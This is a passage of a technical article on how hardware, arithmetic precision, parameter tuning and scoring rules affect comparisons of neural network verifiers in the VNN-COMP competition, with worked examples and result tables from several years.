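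Teams can use only the combinations of processor and graphics card that Amazon offers. In 2021 they could choose 48 processor threads without a GPU or 8 threads with a V100. ERAN needs both a strong processor and a strong GPU, and its team complained in the report by Bak and colleagues that one had slowed the other on the GPU machine. α,β-CROWN's team also called that machine's processors weak and expected the verifier's MILP steps to help more on a machine with a strong processor and a strong GPU.

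The 2021 ACAS Xu results are consistent with the ERAN team's complaint. ERAN ran this benchmark without its GPU, so it presumably had 8 threads while nnenum had 48. nnenum came first, settling 185 of the 186 instances, and ERAN came seventh with 171. The top three tools all ran on the CPU machine, although some of their lead over ERAN may come from better algorithms for small networks.

The g5, available since 2022, has four times as many threads as the p3 and suits tools that rely on both the CPU and the GPU. It suits NNV less well because NNV uses the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees, and its other methods have half the threads they would have on the m5.

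In 2020 every team used only CPUs, according to Brix and colleagues. In 2026 the eight highest-placed tools all ran on the g5, which has a GPU. However, NNV came fifth while hardly using its GPU, which weakens the evidence that GPUs helped these tools place highly.

### Same machine, same price or same energy

The organisers could instead run every tool on one machine. If it had a GPU, tools such as nnenum would leave that expensive part idle, and GPU tools would have an advantage. If it had no GPU, tools designed to process batches on a GPU would lose most of their speed. This rule is best for users who already own that machine.

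Comparing tools on rented machines of equal price favours those that can use the whole machine on one instance, because VNN-COMP runs instances one at a time. RPM had no parallel implementation in 2021, so most of its machine's 48 threads were idle. Many users could avoid this by running several instances at once.

Suppose a CPU tool needs 40 seconds per instance on one thread and a GPU tool needs 1 second on the whole card. The GPU tool is 40 times faster on a single instance. But if 64 copies of the CPU tool ran on the m5 without slowing each other down, they would finish 64 instances in 40 seconds, or one every 0.63 seconds. For 10,000 properties, the CPU tool would then be faster and cheaper. In practice the copies share cores and memory, and if this made each copy more than 1.6 times slower, the GPU tool would be faster again.

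CPU time adds up the time each processor core spends running a tool, so comparing it removes the advantage of having many cores. The comparison favours single-threaded tools, because parallel ones use extra CPU time to coordinate their threads. It is unsuitable for GPU tools because it leaves out the work done on the graphics card.

Energy use can be compared across processors and graphics cards. Idle components also draw power, so an energy comparison favours tools that use the whole machine for a short time over tools that use one core for a long time. Measuring energy would be hard in VNN-COMP, which runs on rented cloud machines, because customers usually can't read the power consumption of these machines.

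### A comparison corrected for price

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared five CPU verifiers and three GPU verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per classifier. Every tool ran at its default settings for up to an hour per instance. Each CPU verifier had one core and 3 GB of memory, and each GPU verifier had a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

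One study first reported CPU and GPU verifiers separately, in CPU seconds and GPU seconds. To compare them jointly, it used the hourly prices of similar Amazon machines, $0.0464 for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for a GPU machine. Because the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much, the study cut the GPU verifiers' time limit by that factor, from an hour to 77 seconds.

The next table shows how many instances the GPU verifiers solved before and after the cut. It covers ReLU networks and pixel changes of up to 0.012, with 2,500 instances each for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). β-CROWN is the main method behind α,β-CROWN, and BaDNB belongs to OVAL.

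| Verifier | Digits, 1 hour | Digits, 77 s | Photographs, 1 hour | Photographs, 77 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |
| Best CPU verifier | 1,799 (VeriNet) | – | 915 (Neurify) | – |

When given a small fraction of the time, the GPU verifiers still solved at least 95% of the instances they had solved before, and the best of them still beat every CPU verifier on both data sets. CPU verifiers remained useful, however, because over a wider range of pixel changes, Marabou solved the most digit instances that no other verifier could.

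Correcting for price changed runtimes much more than it changed the number of solved instances. On digit classifiers that use the tanh function instead of ReLU, VeriNet took an average of 55 CPU seconds per solved instance and β-CROWN took 1.16 GPU seconds. β-CROWN was 47 times faster in raw runtime, but at the study's prices both tools cost about 0.07 cents per solved instance. The averages don't cover the same problems, though, since VeriNet solved 556 instances and β-CROWN solved 319.

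The factor of 46.9 depends heavily on the choice of machines. The CPU price seems reasonable, because a 64-thread machine at three dollars an hour also costs about 4.7 cents per thread. But the GPU machine has 32 processor threads, and Amazon has offered the same graphics card with four threads for about a quarter of the price. Using that smaller machine would reduce the factor to about 11. König and colleagues call their joint analysis illustrative because it rests on many assumptions. In a later thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), König still considers it challenging to compare CPU and GPU verifiers without bias.

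### Precision and the strength of a proof

A tool's speed also depends on how precisely it calculates. Most programs store numbers in 32 or 64 bits, which gives about 7 or 16 significant digits, and round the result of every operation. Rounding errors can make a verifier report a false property as proven. For example, suppose the correct digit's score can fall 0.00001 below another digit's score. If rounding raises the computed lower bound on the difference from −0.00001 to 0.00001, the tool will wrongly report that the correct digit always scores higher.

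Rounding-safe arithmetic prevents such mistakes by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. ERAN used it in 2021, with 64-bit numbers. Its team wrote that 64-bit arithmetic is up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some GPUs, and that the safe version needs four times as many operations. Together, these can make the calculations up to 64 times slower. At that speed, a branch-and-bound tool whose cases double with each split would complete six fewer levels of splits in the same time.

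ERAN's slowdown in the competition was probably smaller than this. At peak speed, a V100 is only twice as slow with 64-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, which suggests a total slowdown factor of about 8. An A10G is 64 times slower with 64-bit numbers. The difference is smaller for programs that spend most of their time moving data, since 64-bit numbers take up only twice the space. Still, a tool that does most of its arithmetic in 64 bits on the GPU could run much slower on the newer A10G, even though the two machines cost about the same per hour.

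Safe arithmetic in a verifier doesn't protect the whole proof if the verifier also relies on an ordinary LP solver. For example, ERAN's guarantee did not cover the results it received from Gurobi.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) warned that verifiers that neglect rounding errors can give wrong results. Brix and colleagues later wrote that few or none of the competition's tools were safe against such errors, and that the problem was worse for tools that used 32 bits to gain speed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that none of the verifiers they tested, whether 32-bit or 64-bit, could guarantee a network's behaviour in actual use.

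The summary table in the 2021 report lists the precision of 12 tools. ERAN was the only one listed as rounding-safe. Four used 64 bits, Debona used 32, five could use either, and Marabou relied on its LP solver's default settings. The 2026 summary table has no column for precision. PyRAT's team describes the tool as rounding-safe on the CPU, but PyRAT ran on a GPU machine and can use either processor, so it is unclear which of its results have this guarantee.

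The scoring gives teams little reason to use safer arithmetic. A correct proof earns 10 points at any precision. A wrong one loses 150 points, but normally only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples by running the network on them. If the outputs violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample received full points, but tools that had claimed a proof lost nothing. This rule is reasonable because the organisers' own run also contains rounding errors, but it means a false proof caused by rounding can easily go unpunished.

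If one tool proves a property in 5 seconds with 32-bit arithmetic and another takes 60 seconds with rounding-safe arithmetic, the first is faster but its answer is less reliable. Dividing the second tool's time by 64 would not make the comparison fair, because the slowdown depends on the card and on how much of the runtime is arithmetic. Running both tools at the same precision would be better.

Developers may also be able to make proofs safe without doing the whole search in slow arithmetic. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN are valid for any permitted choice of slopes, so a tool could optimise the slopes in 32 bits and repeat only the final pass in the slower, safe arithmetic. If the optimisation takes 50 passes and the safe pass takes as long as 64 ordinary ones, bounding a subproblem would take as long as 114 ordinary passes. This is about 2.3 times as long as using 32 bits throughout, while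 doing every pass in safe arithmetic would take 64 times as long. The tool would have to split the subproblem further whenever the safe pass failed to confirm the bound.

### Comparing results from different years and machines

In the first VNN-COMP, held in 2020, teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 CPUs and 16 to 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues consider the reported results not comparable because of these hardware differences.

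The lack of standard hardware also made it hard to explain progress a year later. In 2021, tools did much better on two sets of problems from the 2020 competition, ACAS Xu and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, but Bak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the speed-up came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

Standard machines have made later years easier to compare, but the list of machines changed in 2022, and teams can switch from one machine to another. To separate the effects of tool and hardware, someone would have to run the old tool on the new machine. If $T(a, m)$ is the runtime of tool $a$ on machine $m$, then

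$$\frac{T(\text{old},\text{old})}{T(\text{new},\text{new})} = \frac{T(\text{old},\text{old})}{T(\text{old},\text{new})}\cdot\frac{T(\text{old},\text{new})}{T(\text{new},\text{new})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the hardware's contribution and the second is the tool's. Suppose the old tool takes 120 seconds on the old machine and 40 on the new one, and the new tool takes 10 seconds on the new machine. The total speed-up of 12 is then a factor of 3 from the hardware times a factor of 4 from the tool. Running the new tool on the old machine could give a different split, especially if the new tool depends on a GPU that the old machine lacks.

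The competition reports give the exact code version for most tools, so old tools could in principle be rerun on newer hardware, but old GPU programs may need library versions that don't support newer cards. The test problems also have to remain hard enough. The organisers kept the image classifiers from 2020 as an unscored benchmark, but by 2022 so few instances remained unsolved that the benchmark could hardly measure further progress. Brix and colleagues suggest carrying over one particularly challenging benchmark from each year.

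Some papers copy runtimes from an old competition and print them beside new measurements. This saves the authors from installing many tools and obtaining their licences, but their machine is often newer than the competition's, which makes their method look better than it is. If their machine is twice as fast, a new tool that takes 40 seconds on it would take 80 on the old one, making it slower than a competitor with a copied time of 60 seconds.

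Multiplying all the runtimes copied from a competition by one correction factor doesn't make them comparable with runtimes measured on a newer machine. A newer graphics card may make one tool three times faster and do nothing for another that runs on the CPU. Timeouts are even harder to correct. A tool that failed to solve an instance within 116 seconds in the competition might solve it in 70 seconds on the newer machine, but there is no way to tell from the copied results.

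Copying counts of solved instances from another paper is safer than copying runtimes. In the study by König and colleagues, cutting the time limit by a factor of 47 reduced the number of ReLU instances the GPU verifiers solved by at most 5%, so a machine twice as fast would probably have changed those counts very little. But that result comes from a one-hour limit, and counts may change more when the limit is 20 seconds. If authors can't rerun every competing verifier, they should at least rerun the strongest one on their own machine.

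## Parameter tuning for known benchmarks

A verifier's speed on a given machine can depend heavily on its parameters. König notes that most verifiers have dozens of parameters or rely on solvers that have many of their own. VNN-COMP teams choose their parameters for benchmarks that they largely know in advance, so a competition result may be better than a new user would get from the same tool.

### What teams can tune

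Whether a verifier finishes can depend on what it splits on. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. Halving the range of each input three times gives 32,768 pieces, which a GPU tool can bound quickly. The images in the CIFAR-100 benchmark have 3,072 inputs, so halving every range once would give $2^{3072}$ pieces. A verifier would make no useful progress on these images by splitting on inputs, so it has to split on ReLUs instead.

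Teams also decide how much computation to use for each bound. Raising the number of optimisation passes from 10 to 50 makes each subproblem take about five times as long, so it reduces total runtime only if the number of subproblems falls by more than a factor of five. That may happen on a deep network with loose initial bounds, but is unlikely on a small one. Batch size also has to suit the network and the graphics card's memory.

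The best amount of time to spend on attacks before attempting a proof depends on how many properties are false. α,β-CROWN found 127 violations and 25 proofs on the CORA benchmark in 2026, so a thorough attack is worth the time there. The ViT benchmark has 200 instances about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and excludes every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts had found a violation. A tool that attacks each instance for 10 seconds first would spend up to 33 minutes on ViT, probably without finding a violation. A team that has read the benchmark's description can switch the attack off, which makes its tool faster on ViT without improving the algorithm.

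Teams also need a threshold on network size for calling a MILP solver, because the solver may use up the whole time limit on a large network. α,β-CROWN uses its MILP method only for smaller networks.

α,β-CROWN reads such choices from configuration files. A published file for ACAS Xu makes the tool split on inputs and bound 1,000 subproblems at once. It skips the incomplete proof attempt that would otherwise come before branching, limits the optimisation of bounds to 10 iterations, and turns on an option that gives slightly looser bounds in less time. All of this is sensible for networks with 300 ReLUs. With the same file on CIFAR-100, input splitting alone would probably ruin the search.

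### How competition teams choose their settings

MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich, came second in 2022. Its developers told Müller and colleagues that they had selected its modes, including input splitting and full MILP encodings, by hand for each benchmark or network type. The tool's precision varied between 32 and 64 bits. NNV's team also chooses its proof methods for each benchmark, and PyRAT's developers described a similar choice of modes in 2025.

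NeuralSAT's developers state in the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues that their tool needs no parameter tuning. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when it solved 2,637 instances and the winner solved 3,164. A verifier can evidently do well without tuning, though nobody has measured how much tuning would have improved NeuralSAT's results.

NeuralSAT may also have been tested, by accident, on unseen problems. The listed versions suggest that its code stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, which would mean its developers finished it before the new benchmarks of 2026 appeared. NeuralSAT earned 85.6% of the best tool's points on CIFAR-100, which dates from 2022, but only 52.6% on a new benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. However, PyRAT, whose team was free to adapt it, fell about as far, from 74.4% to 42.1%, so the new benchmark is probably just harder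 for both tools.

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, has a separate repository for each year's competition, and its team asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. MN-BaB's team gave the same advice in 2022. Someone who installs the winning verifier may therefore get different settings, and perhaps different code, from those used in the competition.

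### Fixed parameters but known networks

As a safeguard against tuning, VNN-COMP participants chose their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets, according to both Müller and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues write only that tool authors provided the parameters, and don't mention a change to the rule.

The safeguard works best where instances are easy to replace. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplies a script for its benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. The script uses an adjustable random seed to pick new points from a test data set and creates properties around them, so a team can't tune its settings to those particular points in advance.

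In 2026, people proposed benchmarks from April to June and teams submitted their tools by mid-July, so the teams had weeks to try out settings on the networks. The competition's online platform also gave them result files for each benchmark as feedback.

The safeguard has no effect for ACAS Xu because the networks and properties never change. A team can time every candidate setting on the same 186 instances that will be scored.

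Many other benchmarks return each year. Fifteen of the 24 in the 2026 main track have a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names, and these contain 2,576 of the 3,373 instances, or 76%. Another, nn4sys, dates back to 2021. Established teams can reuse their earlier settings, while a newcomer has to find its own in a few months. Newcomers can still do well, as Vibecheck did when it came second in its first year.

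Teams propose benchmarks themselves, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. A team knows its own benchmark before anyone else does and may prefer problems that its tool handles well. This advantage has limits, since CORA came only eighth on the CORA benchmark.

The organisers, Ladner and colleagues, list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions, but do not say how they would do it.

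### Automated configuration

Tuning by hand is hard to reproduce, because the result depends on who did it and how long they kept at it. Automated configuration hands the job to a search program. Anastacio (2026), in *Sampling strategies in automated algorithm configuration*, treats it as a problem in its own right. In its usual form, the program looks for the configuration $\theta^*$ with the lowest average cost on a set of tuning instances:

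$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{|I_{\text{tune}}|}\sum_{i \in I_{\text{tune}}} c(\theta, i).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of allowed configurations, and $c(\theta, i)$ is the score of configuration $\theta$ on instance $i$ (lower is better), usually the runtime plus a penalty for timeouts.

A researcher first lists the parameters and their allowed values. Two splitting rules, five batch sizes, five iteration counts, four attack times and three solver thresholds make 600 configurations. Running all of them on 100 instances with a limit of 100 seconds per run could take up to 69 days, so the tuning program can only try some of these runs.

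Before the search starts, the researcher sets some instances aside as a test set. A tuning program times the default configuration on a few of the remaining instances and picks an alternative, either at random or with a statistical model that predicts promising settings from earlier runs. If the alternative is clearly slower on the first few instances, the program drops it. Otherwise the program adds more instances, and the alternative replaces the best configuration so far if it is faster on the larger set. The program repeats this until the time budget runs out. Finally, the researcher runs the chosen configuration and the default on the test set.

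Without a separate test set, the tuned verifier would look faster than it is. Suppose 20 configurations are equally fast, but their measured average runtimes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 20 will then look about 9% faster than average. The tuning program will pick it, but it will be no faster than the others on new instances.

How the researcher splits the instances also matters. If images for the same network end up in both the tuning and test sets, the test shows that the settings carry over to new images, but not to new networks. VNN-COMP's safeguard has the same limitation, even for benchmarks with new properties. Someone who wants to know how a tuned verifier will perform on their own network needs a test set with networks that weren't used for tuning.

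### How much tuning gains

In *Speeding up neural network robustness verification via algorithm configuration* (2022), König, van Rijn and Hoos tuned the commercial MILP solver inside two verifiers, Venus and MIPVerify, without changing the verifiers' own methods.

At first this didn't work well. As König describes in the later thesis, no single configuration clearly beat the default in average CPU time. New settings could be 500 times faster on one instance and run out of time on another. An invented example with two instances and a 1,000-second limit shows how such a configuration can be valuable and still lose on average:

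| Seconds | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New configuration | 0.2 | 1,000 (timeout) | 500 |
| Both in parallel, wall-clock time | 0.2 | 100 | 50 |
| Both in parallel, CPU time | 0.4 | 200 | 100 |

König, van Rijn and Hoos therefore built a portfolio, a set of configurations that run in parallel until one of them finishes. They used a method called Hydra, which adds one configuration at a time. If $c_P(i)$ is the cost of the current portfolio on instance $i$, the next configuration is the one that minimises

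$$\sum_{i} \min\bigl(c_P(i),\, c(\theta, i)\bigr).$$

A configuration that fails on most instances can still enter the portfolio if it is very fast on the instances where the others are slow.

The portfolios reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. These savings are in CPU time, so they don't come just from using more cores. Changing the solver had an effect of similar size in the test by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, where MIPVerify took 5.4 times as long with CBC as with Gurobi. A comparison that uses the same solver for every method but tunes it for only one could therefore still be very unfair.

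Some other parameters hardly matter. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests a branching rule that α,β-CROWN uses only for the first splits before switching to another. On each of six image classifiers, the tool solved the same number of instances whether it used the rule for 1, 5 or 10 splits. Average times differed by 4% to 18%. The fastest setting was 5 for four classifiers and 10 for the other two. Choosing the fastest setting for each classifier would lower the sum of the six average times by about 4% compared with using 10 everywhere, and some of that difference may be noise.

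Logic solvers provide a larger test on problems held back from tuning. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) compares tuned configurations of the solver cvc5 with the official version in 13 categories of problems. The number of test problems solved per category rose by a geometric mean of 7.8% on the 2026 problems and 6.8% on the 2025 problems. Most of the benefit came from a few categories. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, the count rose 33% in 2026, from 481 to 640, while the total over all categories rose only 3.3%. In nonlinear real arithmetic, the tuned cvc5 solved 52 fewer problems in 2026 and 229 fewer in 2025.

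*Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) covers α,β-CROWN as a whole, and Ladner and colleagues cite it on the complexity of configuring a modern verifier. The gains for MILP solvers and cvc5 shouldn't be assumed to hold for α,β-CROWN, since much of its computation is bound propagation on a GPU.

### Tuned methods against default rivals

Researchers who publish a new verification method usually know its parameters well and have spent months running it on the instances in their paper. They often download the competing tools shortly before the deadline and run them with default settings. Suppose two verifiers each take 40 seconds with default settings and 20 seconds after tuning. If one team tunes only its own verifier, its paper will report a twofold speed-up over an equally fast one.

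Developers can tune a verifier to known benchmarks without intending to cheat, because fixing a slow case during development is a form of tuning, even if they think of it as debugging. A rival's published configuration files may also cover only the VNN-COMP benchmarks, so anyone running that verifier on new networks would have to guess the settings. König criticises authors for often creating benchmarks solely to evaluate their own method, and for rarely making clear how they chose the methods to compare it with. As a result, several methods are claimed to be the state of the art, although nobody has compared them directly.

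König's comparison of CPU and GPU verifiers used default settings because practitioners would probably run the tools that way. On the colour photographs, OVAL's BaDNB solved 504 more instances than β-CROWN, although α,β-CROWN had easily beaten OVAL in the 2021 competition. Only 102 of the photograph instances solved by any GPU verifier were proofs, so BaDNB must have found at least 402 more violations than β-CROWN. A weaker default attack in β-CROWN could explain this, as could a difference in how the tools treat images that the network already misclassifies. The comparison also used different networks from the competition, so tuning is only one possible reason for the reversal.

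Authors can reduce the bias with little effort by sending their instances to the developers of the strongest competing verifier and asking which settings to use. If the developers don't reply, authors can also run their own method with its default settings and report both the tuned and default results.

### SuperSimple as a baseline

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, one of the 2026 organisers, entered SuperSimple to find out how well a simple verifier performs. SuperSimple first attacks with projected gradient descent, then tries the bound propagation method CROWN, then a version of CROWN that optimises the bounds. If none of these settles the instance, it answers "unknown".

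SuperSimple scored 665.3 points and came ninth of 13, ahead of ACT with 650.3 and nnenum with 489.3. The benchmark results of SuperSimple and the winner show where the expert tool's extra effort pays off:

| Benchmark | Instances | Violations, SuperSimple | Violations, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA benchmark | 180 | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
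| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |

On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple solved only five fewer instances than the winner and seven more than the CORA verifier. The number of instances solved on such a benchmark no longer distinguishes well between good verifiers. If a sophisticated tool does worse there than SuperSimple, the problem may be its settings or its attack. NNV, which searches for violations with random inputs, found only 104 on the CORA benchmark and 12 on CIFAR-100, and tailoring elsewhere cannot compensate for this shortfall.

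SuperSimple produced zero proofs on CIFAR-100, but the benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could verify, which are the instances that suit SuperSimple best. It would probably do better on an unfiltered set of images.

A comparison with SuperSimple can't show how much of the winner's lead comes from tuning, because α,β-CROWN also branches and uses a GPU. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark provides better evidence. Kaulen built it from runs of α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration, choosing 24 instances solved within 100 seconds, 18 solved in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and 18 that timed out at 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. The standard configuration would have solved between 24 and 42 in six minutes on Kaulen's machine, so the competition settings may have helped a great deal or not at all. Running the standard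 configuration on the competition machine would show how much they helped.

### Ways to control for tuning

Running every tool on its defaults takes little effort and matches what many users do, but it penalises research tools whose developers never tried to choose good defaults. It also wouldn't stay neutral for long in a yearly competition, because teams would soon pick defaults that suit the benchmarks.

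VNN-COMP could instead allow only one configuration per tool for all benchmarks. A tool could still adjust its settings automatically, for example by splitting on inputs whenever a network has fewer than ten inputs. Such rules also work on new networks, so users would benefit from them. The organisers would have to watch for rules that just recognise a benchmark, such as one that applies only to networks with exactly five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

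Equal tuning budgets are the best control for a paper about algorithms. Each method gets the same configuration program, tuning instances and machine time. Equal budgets don't remove the advantage a mature tool has from years of earlier work on its defaults, and a method with 50 parameters may need a larger budget than one with five. Tuning every tool in a competition this way would also be expensive. Ten hours for each of 13 tools on each of 24 benchmarks would take 3,120 hours and cost about $9,400 at three dollars an hour.

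Unseen benchmarks directly test whether settings carry over. The organisers could retrain a known architecture with a new random seed after the submission deadline, which would be easy for safeNLP's tiny networks but would take a lot of computation for VGGNet16. They could also use Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A 2026 benchmark already contains networks made this way, but teams received them in advance. If the benchmarks used entirely new types of network, some tools would fail on unsupported operations, so the results would partly measure how complete each tool's parser is.

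Teams could report their tuning under any rule. They could publish their configuration files, which is easy to do and makes the settings easy to check, and state how many hours they spent. The hours are harder to verify, but even a rough figure would show whether a result took an afternoon or a month. Running every tool a second time on its default settings would be the most informative addition. Based on the time limits of the 2026 main track, this would cost at most about $5,200 in machine time, and comparing the two runs would show how much tuning had helped each tool.

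Developers can argue that expert tuning shows what their tool can do. An aircraft manufacturer that has to verify one collision-avoidance network can afford to pay a specialist for weeks, and would learn little from a ranking of tools at their default settings. Poor settings can also make a good method perform so badly that other researchers might abandon it. König considers the developer's and the practitioner's perspectives equally valid.

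The reply is convincing for users who will also tune, and whether they should depends mostly on how many properties they have to verify. Trying 100 configurations on 50 instances for a minute each takes 83 hours. If the result saves 30 seconds per instance, it takes 10,000 instances to recover that time. For the 186 instances of ACAS Xu, tuning would waste machine time. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties to build the new benchmark, and the same saving per instance there would total 500 hours.

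## How time limits, scores and averages turn runtimes into rankings

On the ACAS Xu benchmark at VNN-COMP 2021, nnenum and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 instances, but nnenum scored 100% and α,β-CROWN 90.7%. The entire gap came from bonus points for speed. VNN-COMP has since dropped those points, so the same results would now earn both tools 100%. How much a difference in runtime affects a ranking therefore depends on the scoring rule or, in a research paper, on the kind of average it reports.

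### Time bonuses in 2021 and 2022

Under the 2021 rules that Bak and colleagues describe, a tool earned 10 points for a proof. It also earned 10 for a counterexample, or only 1 if random tests or a simple attack could find one. It lost 100 points for a wrong answer. The fastest tool on each instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. Müller and colleagues kept these bonuses in 2022 but gave 10 points for every valid counterexample.

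Several tools often shared the bonus for the fastest time because of the 1-second floor and the 0.2-second margin for ties. On ACAS Xu, the organisers awarded this bonus 759 times for 186 instances, or about four tools per instance.

nnenum and α,β-CROWN each produced 138 proofs and 47 counterexamples there. Since 28 of the counterexamples were easy ones, each tool had 157 results worth 10 points and 28 worth 1 point:

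$$157 \times 10 + 28 \times 1 = 1598.$$

nnenum was fastest on 155 instances and, judging by its score, second on two, which added 312 points. α,β-CROWN was fastest on 67 and added 134. The next table splits the scores of the top seven tools in this way.

| Tool | Solved | Points for answers | Time bonus | Score with bonus | Score without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 185 | 1,598 | 312 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
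| VeriNet | 185 | 1,598 | 254 | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Marabou | 183 | 1,578 | 231 | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| OVAL | 185 | 1,598 | 196 | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Venus | 184 | 1,588 | 190 | 93.1% | 99.4% |
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 1,598 | 134 | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| ERAN | 171 | 1,458 | 48 | 78.8% | 91.2% |

Marabou finished ahead of OVAL although it solved two fewer instances. Being fastest on five instances earned as much as solving one more, so a tool could make up for missing answers with speed on easy problems. On the 28 easy counterexamples, the bonus for the fastest time was worth twice as much as a correct answer.

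The bonus also did not depend on how much faster the winning tool was. A tool that beat its closest rival by 0.3 seconds received the same 2 points as one that was ten times faster, so small timing errors mattered whenever two tools had similar runtimes.

The bonuses mattered less over the whole competition. Subtracting them from the results of all eight scored benchmarks gives these approximate totals:

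| Tool | Total with bonuses | Total without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 800 |
| VeriNet | 705.0 | 731 |
| ERAN | 643.4 | 669 |
| OVAL | 581.8 | 593 |
| Marabou | 339.0 | 371 |
| Debona | 201.9 | 195 |
| Venus | 189.2 | 200 |
| nnenum | 184.6 | 189 |

Without bonuses, α,β-CROWN would have had the highest possible total, because no other tool earned more points than it did for answers on any benchmark. The top five would have kept their order, but Debona and Venus would have swapped sixth and seventh place. ERAN would have led OVAL by about 76 points, so the error in its startup overhead would not have put third place in doubt.

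A speed bonus can still separate tools on a benchmark that has become too easy. Without the bonus, four tools would have tied for first place on ACAS Xu, although users would have noticed clear differences in waiting time. But shorter time limits or harder instances can also separate tools, without depending on differences of a few tenths of a second.

### Only the time limit counts since 2023

The organisers dropped the time bonus in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* already describes the current rule, which gives no bonus and uses the measured overhead only to adapt the time limits. The 2024 and 2025 reports repeat its phrase "as opposed to previous years", which makes the change look more recent than it is. The organisers also raised the penalty for a wrong answer in 2023, from 100 to 150 points.

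If $t$ is a tool's runtime after the overhead adjustment and $L$ is the time limit, a correct answer now earns

$$\text{points}(t) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } t \le L,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > L.\end{cases}$$

On one ACAS Xu instance from 2021, nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points. Venus took 10.5 seconds and received 11. VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN took 41.1, 62.5 and 64.8 seconds and received 10 each. Under the present rule, all five would receive 10 points, even though nnenum was ten times faster than α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN would have exceeded the 116-second limit and lost all 10 points if it had taken 1.8 times as long, while nnenum could have taken 18 times as long without losing any.

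Runtime distortions therefore matter only for instances that a tool solves near the limit, and the number of such instances varies between benchmarks. It can be estimated from how many more instances a tool solves each time the limit doubles. If that number is $g$, then running $f$ times slower costs the tool about

$$\Delta N \approx g \log_2 f$$

instances. When König, Bosman and colleagues cut the limit for GPU verifiers from an hour to 77 seconds, the largest loss was 115 of 2,500 instances. Because the cut amounts to about 5.6 halvings, $g$ is about 21, or 0.8% of the instances. On such a benchmark, a tool that ran 20% slower would lose about five instances.

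The Challenging Certified Training benchmark is much more sensitive. By design, 18 of its 60 instances took α,β-CROWN's standard configuration between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and the average limit of six minutes lies in that range. If these runtimes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, $g$ is about 5, or 9% of the benchmark. A processor twice as fast or a better-tuned batch size could therefore noticeably change a tool's score.

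Benchmark proposers also influence the ranking when they choose the time limits. Longer limits favour tools whose bounds take a lot of computation but help later in a run, over tools that settle easy problems quickly.

### Benchmark weights and wrong answers

A tool's score on each benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's points, so every benchmark counts equally in the total, however many instances it contains. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had the best result on Challenging Certified Training with 38 solved instances, so each one was worth 2.6 percentage points. If the best tool on safeNLP solved nearly all of its 1,080 instances, each was worth about 0.09 points, and one instance of the harder benchmark counted as much as about 28 safeNLP instances.

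Weighting benchmarks equally limits how much slow startup can lower a tool's total score. safeNLP supplies 32% of the main track's instances but only one of its 24 benchmark scores. A tool that failed to solve half of the safeNLP instances because it started slowly would lose at most 50 of 2,400 possible points. If the ranking simply counted solved instances, the tool would lose up to 540 of 3,373.

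The ranking can therefore differ from the order by number of instances solved. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV solved 1,101 instances and came fifth, while nnenum solved 1,596 and came sixth. NNV had entered 15 benchmarks and nnenum 11, and a tool gets no points for a benchmark it doesn't enter. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, Bright solved 57 more instances than NNV but finished two places lower, having entered 11 benchmarks to NNV's 19. The ranking favours tools that support many types of network, which is reasonable for choosing a general-purpose verifier but can hide the best one for a particular problem. In 2021, for example, nnenum had the highest score on ACAS Xu but came eighth overall.

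Tool teams also help decide which benchmarks count in the main ranking. According to Brix and colleagues, since 2024 the main track has contained the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the others go into a separately scored extended track. A benchmark that few tools support is therefore likely to fall outside the main ranking.

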